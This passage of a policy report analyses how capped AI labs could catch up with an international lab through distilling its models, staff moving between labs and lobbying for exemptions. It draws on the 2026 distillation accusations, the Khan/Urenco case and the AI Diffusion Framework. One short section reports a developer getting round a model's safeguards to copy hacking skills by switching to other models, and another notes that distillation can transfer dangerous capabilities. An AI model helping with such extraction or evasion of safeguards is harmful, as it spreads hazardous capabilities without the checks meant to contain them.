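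China never agreed to the controls, so its companies have a strong motive to evade them and its government to replace the restricted chips. By August 2026, Chinese-made chips dominated the domestic market, according to James. Epoch AI expects China's supply problems to keep the gap from narrowing much over the next two or three years, but is much less sure about the longer run. A treaty that gave the lower tier a share of the benefits would weaken the motive to build a rival supply of chips, and its members would have accepted inspection in advance. But the treaty would also need their continued consent. Whereas Washington could tighten its export rules in November 2026 without asking Beijing, an international lab that wanted a lower cap would have to persuade the countries it was holding back.

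## Distillation from American frontier models

Chinese developers may lag American ones by so little partly because they train on the outputs of American models. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that observers have wrongly taken the resulting progress as proof that export controls fail. If distillation did shorten the Chinese lag, that lag overstates how fast capped labs could catch up with an international lab that gave outsiders no access to its models.

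### How a student model learns from a teacher

In distillation, a stronger model, the teacher, answers a set of prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks. The developer discards the bad answers and trains a weaker model, the student, to predict the remaining ones word by word. Without a teacher, the student would have to attempt each hard problem many times, and most attempts would fail and teach it little.

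How much the student learns depends on what it gets from the teacher:

- Text outputs show the student what a good answer looks like, but not how the teacher reached it.
- Reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that some models write before they answer, also show the method, which the student can try on other problems.
- Full output probabilities show how likely the teacher thought every possible next word was, including the ones it did not choose. Companies that sell access to their models generally withhold them.
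- Grades let the student learn from its own attempts. The student writes several answers, the teacher scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely.

With full probabilities, training typically minimises the following quantity at each word:

D = Σ p(w) × ln( p(w) / q(w) )

Here p(w) is the probability the teacher assigns to word w, q(w) is the probability the student assigns to it, and the sum is over the whole vocabulary. D is zero when p and q are equal for every word.

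### How much ability the student gains

For its 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek compared two ways of training an open-weight Alibaba model with 32 billion weights. One copy learned by trial and error, without a teacher, and another trained on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared mostly with R1.

| Test | Learned by trial and error | Distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (high-school mathematics contest) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
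| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |

Distillation closed about three quarters of the gap to the teacher in mathematics and two thirds in programming, but less than half in science, probably because the science questions depend more on factual knowledge, which a model mostly gets from pre-training.

Training can take very little compute. Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained a similar Alibaba model on just 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google model. Its score on the same mathematics contest rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. The training took seven hours of H100 time, or about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at the chip's rated speed, which is a forty-thousandth of MAGIC's cap. Training on 59,000 examples instead took 394 hours, and the resulting model solved only one more of the 30 problems.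 The student model probably had most of the necessary knowledge already, and the traces taught it to use that knowledge.

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares two ways to further train a small model that had already learned from a larger one's answers. The model started at 55.0% on the contest. Trial and error raised its score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU-hours. Having the model write its own answers and learn from the larger model's probabilities for each word raised the score to 74.4% and took 1,800 GPU-hours. The second method used about a tenth of the compute, but this comparison covers only the last stage of training.

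All three experiments used mathematics contests, where answers are short and easy to check. Student models do worse on tasks their training examples don't cover. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues trained models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged their answers competitive with ChatGPT's, but the models made little or no progress on tasks that were rare in the training data. The White House similarly said in an April 2026 memo, as summarised by ASIS International, that distilled models can appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

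Reasoning traces may transfer abilities more widely. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes internal research in which distillation moved a student model closer to dangerous biological and hacking abilities, even when the training examples contained little about either subject. Anthropic gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Long tasks are harder to copy because small differences add up. If a student departs from what the teacher would do at 1% of steps, it has a 90% chance of getting through ten steps without departing, but only a 13% chance of getting through 200. Once it departs, it may be in a situation that none of its examples cover. Having the teacher grade the student's own attempts helps, because the student learns to recover from its mistakes.

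Distillation alone does not let a developer reach new capabilities, as Ho pointed out. But a developer can use it to catch up cheaply, then continue with trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent therefore overstated this limit when he said that Chinese developers "can never get ahead of us", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek's report more cautiously claims that going beyond current models may still require stronger base models and more trial-and-error training.

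### The 2026 accusations

OpenAI told Congress in February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs' work, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). Later that month, Anthropic published its first counts of exchanges, each consisting of one request to Claude and its reply. It published much larger counts in September.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Main skills or uses sought |
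|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million (May to July) | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) | Reasoning, coding, tool use, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | Coding, tool use |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) | Reasoning, grading |
| Zhipu AI | None | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) | Reasoning, hacking, cleaning and grading training data |
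| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) | Coding, grading |

In between, Anthropic wrote to US senators accusing Alibaba of distilling Claude through nearly 29 million exchanges from April to June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*).

Alibaba's total is almost 190 times the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment. But the exchange counts don't measure how much the Chinese models improved, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting its rivals. Some of the exchanges were not distillation in the strict sense. Anthropic found that Alibaba also used Claude to build training environments and to study model designs. Such help with research could raise a capped lab's algorithmic efficiency even if the lab never trained on the model's answers.

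The House Select Committee on China held a hearing on the issue on 16 April, titled *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge* (2026). The committee's report of the same day, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), accused China of extracting American capabilities through "industrial-scale fraud". Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, testified that all the major US AI companies had made such accusations. Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, agreed that the campaigns were serious but said that distillation improves a model only to a limited extent. He thought China's progress also came from Chinese labs' own innovations, smuggled chips and computing rented abroad.

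A joint September advisory from three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), takes the opposite view and calls distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, and judge that the Chinese government was probably aware. However, the advisory mistakenly lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although both came out after that period.

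Chan's view fits the experiments better. In each of them, the student model had already been through expensive pre-training, and distillation improved how well it used what it had learned. Distillation can still contribute a lot, because recent models have gained most in reasoning and coding.

The sharpest dispute concerned Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in mid-July. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Chow 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that he had shown no evidence (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). A Moonshot employee joked that building a frontier model in the 15 days since Fable's release would be a world record (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).

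Fable had first gone on sale on 9 June, but Anthropic withdrew it three days later and brought it back on 1 July. So Moonshot could have used it for about 17 days before the launch. That is far too short to develop a whole model, but long enough to collect examples and add a final round of training, which took less than half an hour on 16 chips in the *s1* experiment.

China's commerce ministry called the American accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry said that distillation is common practice and that American companies distil Chinese models too, and it threatened countermeasures. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to its story on ABC News. Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at the Chinese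 AI company SenseTime, accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder", Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*.

Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate and widely used method, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether a lab needs permission from the developer of the model it distils. The founders of a two-tier regime would have to settle that question in the treaty. Otherwise a capped lab could distil the international lab's models and reasonably claim to have broken no rule.

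### Defences and their cost to users

Anthropic now shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full trace, which gives a student model less to learn from but also gives honest users less to check when an answer looks wrong. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API customers from editing the parts of a conversation that come before Claude's reasoning, so developers lost some control over their own software. Anthropic also blocks requests that look like distillation and asks some customers to prove their identity. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that AI companies have to trade off preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use.

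More aggressively, the US agencies recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive. In *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), Savani, Trockman, Feng and colleagues tested a related method that makes the teacher model favour words that should harm a student model trained on them. Students learned less from the altered reasoning traces, but the teacher's own accuracy on mathematics problems fell as the researchers strengthened the effect. A company that altered everyone's answers would be selling a worse product. If it altered only suspicious customers' answers, honest customers it had wrongly flagged would unknowingly get worse answers.

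Safeguards against dangerous requests can also obstruct distillation. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of Fable's safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model. If there were an exclusive international lab, capped labs would have no competitor's model to switch to. But the international lab would still have to protect every model that was better than anything a capped lab could build, including older ones.

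### Four release policies for the international lab

Distillation could shorten the capped labs' lag considerably. In the earlier example, a capped lab with a 500-fold compute disadvantage needed 5.7 years to match a frontier model if efficiency tripled each year. If distillation cut the compute it needed tenfold, the wait would fall to 3.6 years. The tenfold figure is illustrative, and published estimates of efficiency growth may already include some distillation. The international lab can prevent this by releasing less, but then its members get less for supporting it.

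| Release policy | What capped labs could copy | What members lose |
|---|---|---|
| No release | Almost nothing, apart from the knowledge that a capability is possible | Nearly all direct benefits, including tools for defence |
| Scientific results only | The results, and narrow skills that a model can learn from them | General-purpose use, and control over which problems the lab works on |
| Supervised access | Skills shown in the answers, and help with their own research | Privacy, speed and some uses that supervisors refuse |
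| Open weights | The whole model, including its full output probabilities | Any power to withdraw the model or reserve it for members |

Publishing only scientific results fits the MAGIC proposal's early plans and protects the gap well. Some risk remains because the results can also be used as training data, and researchers have already trained protein models on structures that AlphaFold predicted. But a model trained on protein structures does not learn to write software or plan an attack. The larger drawback is that members would depend on the lab to choose the right problems, and most of their companies and public services would get no direct use of its models.

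Supervised access is the hardest policy to judge. Members could use the model for much more, while the lab kept the weights, hid the reasoning and recorded every request. But limits on volume would not prevent distillation. In 40 working days, a ministry whose 1,000 employees each asked 20 questions a day would collect 800,000 answers, the same as the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment. Without reasoning traces, the answers would be less useful for training, but a capped lab could still learn a lot from good code or well-planned projects.

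The international lab would also find it harder than Anthropic to refuse customers. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but the international lab's users would include the governments that fund it, whose own capped labs would want to catch up. The international lab would need the right to suspend a member's access after a violation, even if that member had a large share of the votes.

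Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview shows the value and the limits of restricted access. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their own software, while everyone else had to wait for that protection. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic described in September targeted models on general sale, mainly its Opus models, so restricting access probably protected Mythos Preview. But in June Anthropic put a model of the same class, Fable 5, on general sale with extra safeguards. The US agencies say that Moonshot then extracted significant data from Fable 5, which would mean that two months of restricted access delayed copying by little more than two months.

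An international lab could keep a longer lead by releasing only models it had already surpassed. If it delayed each release by two years, capped labs that relied on copying would stay at least two years behind, provided the international lab kept improving its internal models. The delay would preserve this lead but would not guarantee that capped labs stayed below the cap, since even an old model might exceed it. Anthropic also warns that a distilled model does not inherit the safeguards of the model it was trained on, so supervised access to a dangerous model could lead to an unsupervised copy.

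If the international lab released a model's weights, it would lose its lead over capped labs for that model. A capped lab could run the model, train it further and distil it without leaving any record at the international lab. Miotti's draft treaty would forbid capped labs to possess such a model, but then members could not legally use it either. The international lab could safely release the weights only of models that governments were willing to let everyone have.

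### Counting the teacher's compute

If the cap counts only a student's own training run, a capped lab can benefit from a teacher that used hundreds of times more compute than the cap allows. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, which accompany a 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, would close this gap by counting the teacher's training as well:

C_total = C_student + C_data + C_teacher

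C_data is the compute used to generate and prepare the training examples. Suppose a capped lab uses 5 × 10²³ FLOP to train a student on answers from a teacher trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The student's own run is half of MAGIC's cap, but its total, which includes the teacher's training compute, is about 500 times the cap. The rule therefore effectively bans distilling from any model above the cap.

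Counting C_data alone would accomplish very little. If DeepSeek's 800,000 examples had averaged 10,000 tokens each, R1 would have needed about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP to generate them, less than a thousandth of the cap. Nearly all of the benefit comes from the compute used to train the teacher.

Counting all of the teacher's training compute would also affect harmless work. A capped lab that trained a model with 6 × 10²³ FLOP and then used another 6 × 10²³ to make a version that was cheaper to run would exceed the cap, although both runs were legal and the second model might be no better than the first. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge et al., 2025) found that when a developer has to train a teacher for just one student, training the student directly usually makes better use of the compute. Distilling from a lab's own legal models is therefore unlikely to be a good way around the cap, so regulators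 could exempt it and count the teacher's compute only when the teacher is above the cap or belongs to someone else.

A stricter rule would be hard to apply because web pages now contain a great deal of text written by large AI models. Aguirre's method traces every computation that could have influenced a model, stopping only where a person has significantly changed the material. Read literally, the rule could put almost any new model trained on recent web data over the cap. A workable version would have to cover model outputs that a lab collects deliberately and exempt those it picks up by accident.

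Inspectors could not detect distillation by counting operations, because chips perform the same kinds of operations when training on a teacher model's answers as when training on other data. They would need to examine the training data and where it came from. A lab that wanted to hide the source could rewrite the answers or mix them with human text.

Hidden statistical marks in the teacher's answers might help detect distillation. Under favourable conditions, Sander and colleagues could detect that a student had trained on marked text when only 5% of its training data was marked (*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, 2024). Rewriting the answers would weaken this evidence, and the method cannot identify answers that the teacher never marked.

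The international lab would have the best records for detecting distillation. Anthropic traced its February cases from the pattern and origin of requests, and detected MiniMax's distillation before MiniMax had released the model it was training. An international lab that kept every request could do the same, and inspectors could search a capped lab's data for answers matching the international lab's. Members would have to accept that the lab kept a permanent record of what their governments, companies and scientists asked.

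## Knowledge carried by staff, from Urenco to AI labs

Even if an international lab kept its models offline, its methods could spread to other labs when the people who developed them changed jobs. The best-documented precedent is Urenco, a company through which Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany jointly enriched uranium. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist at one of Urenco's Dutch suppliers, learned about its enrichment centrifuges. He then returned home and ran Pakistan's enrichment programme, which produced material for nuclear weapons.

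### What Khan saw and what he took

The three governments had foreseen the risk. Under their 1970 treaty, citizens of any other country could see confidential information only if a joint committee agreed. FDO, a subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch partner, hired Khan in 1972. A British energy minister later told Parliament that nobody had asked the committee about him (Hansard, 1979).

*A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) reports that Khan visited the enrichment plant at Almelo without official clearance within a week of starting work, and that he returned many times with his employers' consent. In September 1974, four months after India's first nuclear test, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister and offered his services. Later that year the Dutch partner had him translate documents on more advanced German centrifuges, which gave him 16 days of unsupervised access to the designs. He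 left in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied parts and materials.

The official Dutch inquiry was more cautious. According to the history website Kernenergie in Nederland, it could not prove that Khan had deliberately taken secret data or passed it on, but considered it plausible that Pakistan had obtained sensitive knowledge through him and had saved considerable time in building a pilot plant. The government gave parliament a heavily edited version in 1980, which left out Khan's access to a newer Dutch design, and released the main text of the original only in 2005.

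The list of suppliers may have been worth as much as the blueprints. Tam Dalyell, the British MP who pressed the government on the case, thought it was possibly the most important thing Khan took, because Pakistan had little industry and could not make many of the parts itself. Pakistan had started buying from Urenco's suppliers in August 1975, while Khan still worked at FDO. *The Khan Affair* (1980), a cable from the US Embassy in The Hague, mentions one export of 6,500 parts from the Netherlands.

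Khan also had more to learn after leaving, and he wrote two letters asking a former colleague for details of certain components. A Dutch court sentenced him to four years in prison over those letters, according to *Dutch government withholds crucial information* (2005), an article by Stop Wapenhandel, a campaign group against the arms trade. An appeal court overturned the conviction because he might never have received the summons.

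Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978, less than two and a half years after Khan's return, but did not have enough for a weapon until the mid-1980s. Libya, one of Khan's later customers, received 20 assembled centrifuges in 1997 and was still importing parts when it gave up its nuclear programme in late 2003. Pakistan had Khan himself, who had worked inside the original project for three years, while Libya relied mostly on deliveries of equipment. The two programmes also differed in many other ways, so the comparison is loose.

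### Why Urenco's partners found out so late

Dutch intelligence began watching Khan soon after he joined FDO, because he asked about things unrelated to his job. His colleague Frits Veerman repeatedly warned FDO's managers, who did not listen, as an MP recalled in a 2006 debate in the Dutch lower house. FDO moved Khan off enrichment work in October 1975, but he was able to leave the Netherlands two months later.

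The Dutch authorities then failed to tell Britain and West Germany about the breach, although the treaty required it. Britain asked for a full report only in April 1979, after press stories about Khan. The minister said he had received no satisfactory explanation for the silence. Dalyell guessed that people in The Hague found the truth too embarrassing. Ruud Lubbers, economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, gave another reason. According to Dawn, he said the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could follow him. The Dutch justice minister replied that he had found no evidence of American influence, though the criminal file on Khan has disappeared.

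The delay probably helped Pakistan. Britain placed export controls on one important component in November 1978, seven months after Pakistan first enriched uranium. Dalyell argued that Britain would have acted sooner if it had known about Khan.

An international AI lab would face the same conflict of interest, since the country that discovers a leak may be responsible for it. Staff could report suspicions directly to the lab's own inspectors, which would at least keep a single government from suppressing the reports. Screening by nationality would help less than it might have at Urenco, where Khan was an outsider who should never have had access. An international lab would deliberately recruit from its member countries, which would also host the capped labs that most wanted its methods.

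### What a departing researcher can carry

Many AI methods are much easier to carry than a centrifuge design. DeepMind researchers used about 10²³ FLOP, on Barnett's figures, to find a better balance between model size and training data. A researcher can remember the main result, which is to use roughly 20 words or parts of words for every weight, without copying a file. Researchers can also remember what failed. If a lab had to test ten ideas to find one that worked, a recruit who remembers which one it was spares the new employer nine sets of experiments.

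Staff who move cannot bring compute with them, however, so in the formula for the gap they raise A_cap but leave C_cap unchanged. In the earlier example, an international lab with ten times the research effort added about two years to the capped labs' lag by keeping its methods secret. If all those methods leaked through departing staff, the capped labs would recover those two years but would still have to close the compute gap, much as Pakistan still had to buy parts and build a plant.

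The compute gap offers no protection if someone steals a finished model. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The international lab should therefore guard its weights even more closely than its methods, and few of its researchers would need a way to copy them.

It is hard to say how quickly staff moves spread methods, because rivals also learn from publications and from using each other's products. For example, nobody outside the labs can tell how much new hires helped OpenAI's rivals build their own reasoning models after o1. Khan's two and a half years are a poor guide, since much of that time went into buying equipment and building. A capped lab that already had its chips could test a remembered method in days.

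### Trade-secret cases among AI developers

Two American cases show how little the courts can do about staff taking knowledge to a rival. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had admitted stealing secrets about its Grok models to take to OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI. Eight xAI employees had left for OpenAI around the same time, and two of them, including Li, had moved source code to their own devices, according to the Daily Journal. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026 because nothing indicated that the company had told or encouraged them to take the code.

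xAI tried again and lost for good in June. It had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take anything, or that he revealed any secrets in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports. Lin reasoned that if asking about past projects counted as encouraging theft, employers would risk a lawsuit whenever they interviewed someone (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026)). She was judging whether xAI had a case against OpenAI, so the ruling leaves open whether Li stole anything.

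If the case had continued, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI actually used its secrets. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an article from the law firm Beck Reed Riden, calls this one of the hardest questions in such disputes. The training methods behind a finished model can't be determined from the model itself, and two labs can arrive at the same method independently.

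Prosecutors did better against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage for taking thousands of pages of confidential AI documents, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge upheld the theft convictions but acquitted him of espionage. The judge found that the theft had been "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and that the evidence did not prove Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Ding is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

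Both cases began with copied files, which leave traces on company systems. Remembering what worked leaves no such evidence, and under Lin's reasoning a new employer may ask a researcher about earlier work. A treaty that relied on ordinary trade-secret law would therefore miss most of the knowledge staff take with them.

### Waiting periods, compartments and long contracts

The value of MAGIC's non-compete clauses depends on how fast the international lab improves. Suppose capped labs can learn its methods only from former staff, who must wait T years before joining them, and suppose its efficiency grows g-fold a year. The capped labs are then at most T years behind in methods, and the largest efficiency ratio that the wait can protect is:

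A_int / A_cap = g^T

With threefold annual growth, a one-year wait protects a ratio of up to 3 and a two-year wait a ratio of up to 9. The capped labs' overall lag grows by no more than the length of the wait. If the international lab has stopped improving its methods, perhaps because it has paused until there is proof of safety, the wait only postpones the leak, because the lab's two-year-old secrets are still its best.

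Nearly all non-competes are unenforceable in California, where many leading American AI companies are based. A treaty would have to override that law, and any other member's law that protects the right to change jobs. The lab would also have to pay people during the waiting period, or few would sign.

Dividing the work into compartments limits what any one person can take. This failed at Urenco partly because someone needed a translator, and AI research would constantly create similar reasons to give people wider access. An engineer chasing a fault in a training run may have to look at the data, the code and the model's design together. Safety researchers also need broad access because they look for problems nobody predicted. Strict compartments would slow the work that is supposed to justify the lab's exemption from the cap.

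Long contracts reduce the number of people who leave, but one person may be enough to carry the knowledge out. If 1,000 people knew an important method, an annual departure rate of 5% would mean 50 of them left each year. Halving the rate would still mean 25.

### Tracking and interviewing researchers

The most intrusive remedies come from MIRI's draft treaty. Article IX of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft would let international inspectors interview people who used to work on restricted topics, monitor where they live and work, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Each country would also have to create a secure way to report accidental discoveries and set penalties strong enough to deter banned research.

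The case for tracking assumes that few people would need to be tracked. The treaty's notes cite a 2025 interview in which David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people "with a giant dollar amount of compute" to develop a frontier model. Barnett similarly thinks a government would struggle to recruit top researchers for a secret project unnoticed.

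Luan's figure is one executive's guess at how many people could be trusted to lead a very expensive project. A run at MAGIC's cap costs around a million dollars, so a capped lab does not need a leader of that caliber, and the person who brings the method could be fairly junior. The number of people worth tracking is probably in the thousands.

Even that would be feasible. If inspectors interviewed each researcher for a day four times a year, and each inspector did 200 interviews a year, 150 researchers would require three inspectors and 10,000 would require 200. Deciding what to ask would be harder. MIRI's treaty bans the research, so an inspector only has to find out whether someone is doing it. In a two-tier regime, capped labs could legally work on efficiency, so the inspector would have to determine whether a former employee of the international lab had remembered a method or rediscovered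 it, which the employee may not always know.

Barnett points out that tracking also fails if researchers move to a country that refuses to cooperate. He adds that inspectors might not get into classified programmes, and that rules aimed at people would be much less effective once AI systems could do the research. A capped lab with such systems might rediscover a secret without hiring anyone who knew it.

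This surveillance would seriously restrict researchers' civil liberties. Most of them would have done nothing wrong, and the monitoring could last for the rest of their careers. The treaty's notes suggest that governments explore extending crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence at humanity's expense. Some talented people would refuse to join a lab on these terms. Others might leave the field before the rules took effect, or move abroad.

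Safety would also suffer if former staff could not discuss what they had learned, because capped labs would be building capable models too and could use the international lab's findings about how models go wrong. Staff who feared prison might also keep quiet about dangers inside the lab. At Urenco the clearest warning came from a colleague, Veerman, so the rules would need to give people like him a protected way to report dangers.

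Paying former staff to do other work may prevent leaks better than monitoring them. The International Science and Technology Center, which grew out of an American programme to secure Soviet weapons, gave former weapons scientists civilian work. An international lab could likewise fund its former staff to work on safety or on narrow scientific systems. They would still know the lab's methods, but would have less reason to sell them.

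### Hiring from the capped labs

Researchers could also move from the capped labs to the international lab, adding to its research effort and subtracting from theirs. Suppose the international lab started with 20% of the world's research effort and raised its share to 50% by hiring from the capped labs. The ratio of its effort to theirs would rise fourfold, from 1:4 to 1:1. By the formula for secret research given earlier, that would eventually add about 15 months to the capped labs' lag, whether efficiency grew threefold or tenfold a year. To raise its share that much, the international lab would need more chips for experiments as well as more people.

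New staff would also bring the capped labs' methods with them. The international lab would not have to be the best at finding efficient methods if it could keep hiring from whichever lab was. Together with a waiting period for staff who leave the international lab, such hiring could make methods flow mainly inwards and help keep the efficiency ratio from falling below 1.

The lab would have to compete for these people against companies that can offer shares and a free choice of later jobs. Capped labs could train replacements and, where the law allowed, impose their own waiting periods. Member governments might also object to funding a lab that hired away their own companies' best researchers and then restricted their return.

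## The AI Diffusion Framework and lobbying for exemptions

A capped lab can also ask for more compute. An exemption that let it train with ten times the usual compute would let it catch up about two years sooner, the same gain as from the tenfold saving through distillation in the earlier example. The best evidence on whether such requests succeed comes from American export controls, especially the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which the government abandoned two days before exporters had to comply.

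### Quotas for most of the world

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in the last week of the Biden administration. The framework required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, and set out who was exempt and who could expect to get a licence.

Companies based in the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could keep buying advanced AI chips for use in those countries with little more than a signed certificate. For China, Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, the Bureau of Industry and Security would still presume against approving licences. Every other country got a quota, and the bureau would normally approve licences until the quota ran out and refuse them afterwards.

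The quotas used a unit called total processing performance, or TPP, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limits for countries in the middle group convert roughly as follows:

| Route | Limit | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no licence needed | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
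| Ordinary licences, if the government gave security assurances | Up to twice the country quota | 100,000 |
| Trusted company from the middle group | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027, per company per country | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Trusted company from the top group | 7% of the company's AI computing power in any one country, 25% in all countries outside the top group | Depends on the company |

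Under the exceptions, a single trusted company could by 2027 have held more than six times the quota of the country it operated in, and several such companies could have operated in the same country. According to the bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), they had to meet standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting to qualify. Their chips did not count against the country's quota. Small orders apparently didn't count either, because the bureau added up only licensed chips, so thirty small buyers could have imported as much in one year as the quota allowed in three.

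These numbers would not have kept anyone under a low compute cap. At their rated speed, 1,700 H100s take about a week to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap in the MAGIC proposal. A country that pooled its full quota could have performed 10²⁶ FLOP in just over three weeks. The bureau wanted to keep a relative gap, so it set the allowance for trusted companies about 12 months behind the number of chips it expected the largest training runs to need. It let that allowance grow eightfold in under three years.

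### How the line for model weights moved

The framework also introduced the first American export controls on trained models. A company needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, and the bureau would by default deny licences for most destinations. Foreign customers could still use such a model over the internet.

The framework exempted open-weight models of any size. The bureau knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and judged that for the time being the benefits of publishing weights were greater than the risks. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, reasoning that nobody would steal a model when they could download a better one for free.

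That second exemption meant the licensing threshold was no longer fixed. If the best open-weight model had been as capable as a typical closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, closed models up to that size would not have needed a licence. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* points out that this allowed the threshold to rise, and no clause would have lowered it below 10²⁶. Anyone could have raised it by publishing the weights of a strong enough model, including a Chinese company over which the bureau had no authority.

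The bureau would have compared models on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, where open-weight models look closest to the frontier. The control threshold would therefore probably have risen faster than real capability. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a forum post, argues that the exemptions made the control largely symbolic. Open-weight models are now a few months behind on public indexes, so the control would cover only the newest closed models.

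The reasoning makes sense for preventing theft, but it would undermine the caps in a two-tier regime, because one lab that won an exemption and published the resulting weights would raise the limit for all the others.

### Who objected, and who repealed it

Sellers objected before the bureau had published the rule. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, wrote in early January 2025 that it would be among the most destructive ever to hit the American technology industry and would drive foreign customers to Chinese competitors. Nvidia called the rule misguided. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted the security standards but wanted the country quotas removed, arguing that customers who could not count on American chips would turn to China.

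The framework's top group of countries included ten European Union members and left the other 17 under quotas, although all 27 share a single market. The European Commission protested that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Anthropic wanted the framework kept and the allowance for small orders reduced. This position also matched its commercial interest, because it buys computing power and competes with foreign developers.

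On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025). The bureau published guidance the same day on preventing chip diversion and on the use of American chips to train AI models, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025).

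Negotiated deals replaced quotas. That week President Trump toured the Gulf, where Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates announced large purchases of American chips. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement that would let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. The framework's ordinary quota had allowed 50,000 over three years.

The election alone does not seem to explain the repeal. New presidents often discard their predecessors' rules, but lawyers who followed the framework did not expect Trump to discard this one. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) noted in February that the framework seemed to have support in both parties, that the Biden administration said it had consulted the incoming team, and that Trump had rescinded many other orders but left this one in force. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global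 and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) expected the motives behind the framework to keep guiding Trump's officials.

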